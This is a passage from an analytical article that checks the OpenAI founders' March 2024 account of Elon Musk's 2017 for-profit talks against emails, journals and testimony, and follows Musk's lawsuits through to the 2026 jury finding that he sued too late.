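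But Brockman and Sutskever had doubts about Altman too, which the founders did not mention in March 2024. They told him that they hadn't been able to trust his judgment fully because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. They asked why the CEO title was so important to him, since his reasons kept changing, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. So Altman, like Musk, wanted to run the new company. He became chief executive in 2019, and by the time of the post Sutskever had voted to dismiss him and then changed his mind. The post's five signatories, including Altman and Sutskever, may have had reason not to release this email.

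The two men said they would give up equity and personal control to keep working with Musk, and asked all four founders to meet that day, so their message wasn't a rejection either. Musk replied nine minutes later with the email that his lawyers quoted in the 2024 complaint. In it, he threatened to stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to the nonprofit. He added that he wasn't demanding they accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

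The lawyers had quoted his reply without "Honest Thoughts", the email that provoked it, so it reads like a donor defending a charity. Alongside that email, it seems at least partly the reaction of a man whose partners had resisted his terms. Musk, however, testified that the others had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted as much of the company as possible, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He had some grounds for this, since Altman acknowledged being frustrated that the equity split undervalued Brockman and Sutskever.

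### When the money stopped

The founders said that Musk withheld funding in the middle of the talks. He emailed his threat at the end of the talks, but he made his last quarterly gift in May, before they started. At $5 million a quarter, the next gift would have been due around August. So the founders may well be right about the timing, although no released email shows Musk explaining a missed payment that summer.

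Brockman's testimony is consistent with this. He described a 2017 meeting at which he turned down a proposal to give Musk more say and thought Musk was going to hit him. MyJoyOnline reported that the meeting ended with Musk announcing he would start withholding money. TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026) adds that Musk stormed out. If the meeting took place before 20 September, Musk announced the funding cutoff in person before he put it in writing.

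Musk didn't stop funding OpenAI completely. Gonzalez Rogers put his total giving at about $38 million, including $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. That leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly gifts. He paid just under $10 million of the rent after leaving the board. The $38 million already includes those payments, so they can't explain the gap between that figure and the post's $45 million.

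The evidence that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs is weaker. On 20 February 2018 OpenAI (2018) announced that he was "significantly increasing his contribution", and his foundation was among the major donors that year. In an extract from Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley* on Big Think, Altman tells Hoffman that "Elon is cutting off his support" and worries about how to pay people. But Rivlin places this after Musk had walked away, not during the talks. No released record shows how much Hoffman gave or what it paid for.

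Altman testified that OpenAI was running "on a shoestring" with very little cash in hand. Brockman sounded calmer in November 2017, when he wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The two statements don't quite conflict, since a lab can have little money saved and still have enough chips, but later accounts may overstate the crisis.

### Tesla, a coin offering and the farewell

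According to OpenAI, Musk told the others a few weeks after the break that it was a happy accident the for-profit had failed, because it could never have raised enough money. He then began pressing for a merger with Tesla. Brockman's notes of 6 November show that Tesla was already an option. Sutskever said he didn't want it to be OpenAI's only strategy, and Brockman wrote that they would prefer even the nonprofit. This supports the order of events in the post. Gonzalez Rogers also dated a Tesla proposal to 2017, but the "cash cow" phrase she quoted is Karpathy's, from January 2018.

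The post omits another plan, which came in between. In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to it in the middle of the month as a way to raise $10 billion, and that it would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. If so, he accepted a for-profit a second time, four months after his email about staying a nonprofit. The released emails don't settle whether he did. On 21 January Altman warned him that OpenAI's safety staff were worried and that he wanted to consult the whole team. Musk replied "Absolutely", which may mean only that he approved of consulting them.

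Ten days later Musk wrote that he had considered the idea and would not support it, because OpenAI would lose its credibility. In the same email he warned of "certain failure" relative to Google. He named two paths, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and suggested that they might do both at once. Expanding OpenAI would take a stronger board and a major increase in "funds donated", so he was still thinking of it as a charity. He did not endorse Karpathy's view that Tesla was the one path with any hope until the next morning, about 14 hours later. OpenAI's December 2024 post summarized his view as certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", a condition that was not in his email. The founders' summary in March 2024, that he wanted either a merger with Tesla or full control, leaves out the option he had put first.

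In the same email Musk warned that unless things improved he would cut his involvement to near zero and say so publicly. He said goodbye to the staff on 20 February. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year, and said he would work on advanced AI at Tesla, the only place he thought could get that much money. Musk told the jury that he had gone from excitement to losing confidence in his co-founders, and that he concluded only in late 2022 that they were betraying their promise. Gonzalez Rogers noted that when he left he agreed to "continue to donate and advise". On 25 March Zilis had to remind him that he was still technically on the board.

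Her reminder also supports the founders' claim that Musk planned to build a competitor to OpenAI inside Tesla. She reported that Karpathy had three candidates for Tesla's AI team and was drafting an announcement that would take a "full-stack AI lab" angle. She didn't mention AGI, but a month after Musk left OpenAI, his staff were clearly planning something more ambitious than driver assistance.

There is no comparable evidence for the claim that Musk approved of OpenAI's effort to raise billions of dollars. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that Musk was "super supportive of us trying", but they were then discussing donations to the nonprofit. Even if Musk said the same in February 2018, he may not have had a for-profit in mind.

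### The verdict on each claim

| What the founders wrote in March 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| By early 2017 they saw that AGI would take billions a year | Documented with a qualification: the emails date from June and July, and the figure was $10 billion in total |
| They and Musk decided on a for-profit in late 2017 | Documented with a qualification: by mid-September, and without final terms |
| Musk wanted majority equity, initial board control and the CEO's job | Documented |
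| They objected to any one person having absolute control | Documented with a qualification: they nearly accepted his terms first |
| Musk withheld funding during the talks | Documented with a qualification: he kept paying the rent |
| Hoffman covered salaries and operations | Resting on testimony, apart from his larger donation |
| Musk suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla | Documented with a qualification: he also proposed expanding OpenAI |
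| Musk planned an AGI competitor inside Tesla | Documented with a qualification: an AI lab, with no mention of AGI |
| On leaving, Musk put OpenAI's chances at zero | Resting on testimony |
| On leaving, he supported their own path to billions | Resting on testimony |

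## Did the post answer Musk's lawsuit?

The post persuaded most reporters, but a court had to decide whether the founders had made Musk an enforceable promise and broken it. Even if Musk was a hypocrite, he could still have a right to what they had promised him.

### How the state suit ended

OpenAI's first chance to end the case was a demurrer, a request to dismiss a suit because the complaint doesn't amount to a valid claim. The person suing can usually defeat a demurrer, Local News Matters explained, because the judge has to accept their version of the facts. The judge looks only at the complaint, its attachments and a few things that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as public records. OpenAI therefore couldn't use emails from its own website to contradict Musk at this stage, though they would matter later if the case got as far as evidence.

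In *Defendants’ Application for Complex Designation* (2024), filed the day after the post, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that if the case reached discovery, when each side has to hand over documents, the evidence "would show that Musk supported a for-profit structure for OpenAI". So the lawyers treated the founders' main claim as something they would have to prove later.

In the application, which the founders mentioned in their 11 March update, OpenAI's lawyers asked the court to label the suit "complex" and assign it to one specialist judge. They expected many motions, disputes over access to OpenAI's technology, and long court supervision if Musk won. Fortune also read the filing as a warning that more embarrassing emails might come out if Musk continued the suit.

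Musk objected to the label and lost. The court assigned the case to Judge Ethan Schulman and postponed the hearing on OpenAI's dismissal request until the summer, according to Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs. OpenAI*.

OpenAI had filed the demurrer on 27 March, arguing mainly that the Founding Agreement was "make-believe". The company's lawyers said Musk had not shown a written, oral or implied contract and was suing on an agreement he could not "even plead into existence". They also attacked the fiduciary and unfair-business claims, and said the suit was so vague that everyone had to guess what Musk was alleging, according to Law360's *‘Make Believe’ Can’t Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024). Musk replied that a contract can be spread over several documents, and cited a case in which a corporate charter had supported a claim for breach of contract. He argued that it was too early to settle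 whether he had a contract, because that was a dispute about facts.

OpenAI filed a motion to strike Musk's requests for rulings on AGI along with its demurrer. It argued that courts decide real disputes and shouldn't speculate about Q*, an unfinished project that Musk knew almost nothing about. Musk answered that if courts could never review technology in development, OpenAI would say its technology was always in development. He had a point, but it is hard to see how a judge could have assessed the technology any better.

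Jason Lohr, a San Francisco lawyer, told Gazetteer SF that Musk would probably defeat the attempt to have the case thrown out. Joe Dworetzky, a retired litigator who covered the case for Local News Matters, expected the judge to trim the claims but thought a full dismissal unlikely.

The court decided that the case was complex, but no judge ruled on whether Musk had a valid claim. His lawyers withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before the hearing, without giving a reason, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. They used a four-page pre-printed form, according to Local News Matters, and withdrew the suit "without prejudice", which left Musk free to sue again.

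Musk may have withdrawn the lawsuit because he expected to lose, or because he already preferred to start again in federal court, which he did eight weeks later. Either way, the withdrawal is not good evidence that the emails had defeated his case, since he continued it for three months after OpenAI published them.

### Backing one for-profit and objecting to another

Musk can accept nearly everything in the post and still have a good reply. Suppose he did back a for-profit in the summer of 2017, with himself in charge. The talks failed, and he told the others to stay a nonprofit or leave. If they then told him they would stay a nonprofit, his earlier interest in a for-profit didn't give them permission to set one up without him in 2019.

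Two messages in the collected court emails are decent evidence that they did tell him this. On 21 September 2017, the morning after Musk's ultimatum, Altman wrote to him, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A day later, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue with the nonprofit.

Neither message is quite a promise. Altman was saying how he felt, and Zilis was passing on what two other people wanted. She added that the two knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't go off and do something else, so they had apparently not given that guarantee yet.

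Altman's enthusiasm for the nonprofit also had limits. According to Brockman's private journal entry of 6 November, Altman told him and Sutskever that if they weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp".

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal and quoted its most damaging lines in a court filing. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He didn't want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning to convert it without Musk, and that doing so would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

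On 16 January 2026 OpenAI published longer extracts and accused Musk of cherry-picking. According to the company, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever through Zilis in early October that he wanted them to commit to the nonprofit on his terms. They would have to give him two more board seats, promise not to quit for some time, and agree not to poach staff. They considered this but never accepted. OpenAI argues that Brockman was writing about a promise he had decided not to make because he might break it, and that nobody lied to Musk.

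This is convincing for the line about lying. "Don't wanna say that we're committed" is what someone writes when he is trying not to mislead. The context is a much weaker defence of the line about stealing. Brockman called that thought "another realization" just after describing a meeting at which Musk wished them luck with raising money, and nothing in the longer extract makes it less damaging.

One of the lawyers' cuts even helped OpenAI. Brockman predicted that if they converted, Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest with him about still wanting the for-profit "just without him", but the lawyers left out those last three words. A few lines earlier, Brockman had written that "the true answer is that we want him out".

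OpenAI says that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit and that Musk and his staff knew this. It also says Zilis told them Musk might consider a B-corp again, though not for six to nine months. If she did, Musk was not insisting on a permanent nonprofit even after his ultimatum, which would badly weaken his claim that they had reassured him and then betrayed him. But OpenAI quoted no message from her, and its account is hard to reconcile with Brockman's expectation that Musk could correctly call them dishonest.

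Brockman was also judging a plan that the founders didn't carry out. They considered removing Musk from the board but decided against it, partly because Sutskever felt it would be wrong. Musk left voluntarily, and the nonprofit kept control of the company OpenAI set up a year later. "Steal" is therefore a harsh word for what happened in 2019. Still, the founders did create a for-profit without Musk, and Brockman had anticipated the moral objection in his notes.

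The events of 2017 are weaker legal evidence for both sides than they seem. Musk had already made his last quarterly gift by September, so any assurances OpenAI gave him that month can only have secured his rent payments. But if his gifts created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for a particular charitable purpose, then OpenAI owes that duty to the public, and one donor can't release OpenAI from it by changing his mind. Musk's November 2015 email, in which he preferred a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit, is better evidence for OpenAI. He wrote it before he had given any money, so it bears on what he thought he was funding.

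### The emails in federal court

Musk relied much less on the Founding Agreement in his federal complaint of August 2024. That October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers had described what was left of it as a carcass, "now lowercased and shunted to the back of the complaint", behind new allegations of fraud, racketeering and false advertising.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, but she indicated that the case would depend on whether Musk's money had created a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2025). That May she dismissed his claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty. She let him continue with fraud and with unjust enrichment, a claim that someone should return a benefit he had no right to keep.

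OpenAI (2025) asked the judge in October to reject the main remaining claims without a trial. It argued that no charitable trust existed, that Musk would have no standing to enforce one, and that he had filed his constructive fraud claim after the three-year deadline. At a hearing on 7 January 2026, the judge said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not become a for-profit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

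Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, two days before the trial started, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He no longer had to prove that the founders meant to deceive him. He went to trial on claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust.

OpenAI's lawyers made the post's argument to the jury. In her closing speech, Sarah Eddy said that Musk's complaints deserved less weight because he had joined many discussions about a for-profit subsidiary before he left. She also said that nobody had produced evidence of any restriction on his donations or any commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The second argument is more important legally, because if Musk gave his money without conditions, his views on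 for-profits hardly matter.

By then Musk had conceded the founders' main claim. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), he told the court that he had once been in favour of a for-profit. His complaint was that Altman and Brockman were "stealing the charity", since the company had come to overshadow the nonprofit and was making them rich. This position is easier to defend than the one in his 2024 complaint, where he presented himself as the one who told the others to stay a nonprofit. It also makes the four emails less relevant, because they don't show him agreeing to a for-profit that would dwarf the charity.

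Musk's lawyer Steven Molo focused on Altman's honesty, reminding jurors that OpenAI's own board had dismissed Altman in 2023. He told them that the defendants could not win if the jury didn't trust Altman. He was wrong, because the case depended on dates, and OpenAI could use messages Musk had sent or received to show what he had known.

### What Musk knew, and when

The nine jurors only advised the judge, Gonzalez Rogers. She could have rejected their answer because American judges traditionally decide claims like Musk's remaining ones themselves. Both sides had agreed in advance that the verdict form would begin with the statute of limitations, according to The Ringer (2026). On 18 May the jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that they did not go on to the other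 questions.

Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the case the same day. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, The Free Press Journal reported. The clock starts when someone knows about the harm or has good reason to find out about it. Counting back from 5 August 2024, when Musk filed the federal suit, gives cut-off dates of 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022. Devtake lists a third, 14 November 2021, which is three years before Musk added Microsoft as a defendant. If he had kept the state suit going, the first two dates would have been about five months earlier. That probably wouldn't have saved him, because the best evidence against him is older still:

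- On 23 April 2018, two months after he left the board, Zilis told him that Altman was thinking of letting several large companies invest in OpenAI with their return capped at 50 times what they put in.
- On 6 March 2019 Altman sent him a draft of the announcement of the capped-profit company and told him that it had already raised its first round. Musk asked him to make explicit that Musk had no financial interest in "the for-profit arm of OpenAI".
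- In September 2020, after Microsoft took its exclusive licence to GPT-3, Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

The tweet is the most damaging of these. Musk could say that he had accepted the 2019 company because its investors' returns were capped and the nonprofit was in charge, and he made a similar argument at the trial. He said that he had realized what was happening slowly, in three phases, the last starting around 2022, and that he had not read the fine print about OpenAI. But capture by Microsoft was very close to what he sued over in 2024, and he had complained about it publicly almost a year before the earliest cut-off date.

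The best evidence for Musk's side is a text message he sent Altman in October 2022, saying he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion when he had provided most of the early funding, and calling it "a bait and switch". He sued less than two years later, so every claim would have been in time if he had only just found out. The message shows that he was newly angry, but he could have grown angrier about something he had known for years, and a higher valuation is not a new corporate structure. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports, citing the *New York Times*, that the jury found Musk was aware of the restructuring plans as early as 2021.

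OpenAI won on an argument about timing, which the founders had not raised in their March 2024 post. The jury did not rule on the post's argument that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit. It also did not decide whether Altman had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, whether Musk's gifts were specific enough to create a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had breached any such trust. Defence lawyers had also disputed the trust at trial, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

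Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said that Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by stealing a charity. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his statement: "The only question is WHEN they did it!" That wording was unhelpful, because he had just lost the case over when they did it and when he knew.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal would be difficult because what he knew by 2021 is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact. DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers made the same point after the verdict and said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". As of early December 2026, her dismissal still stood and the Ninth Circuit had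 not ruled on it.
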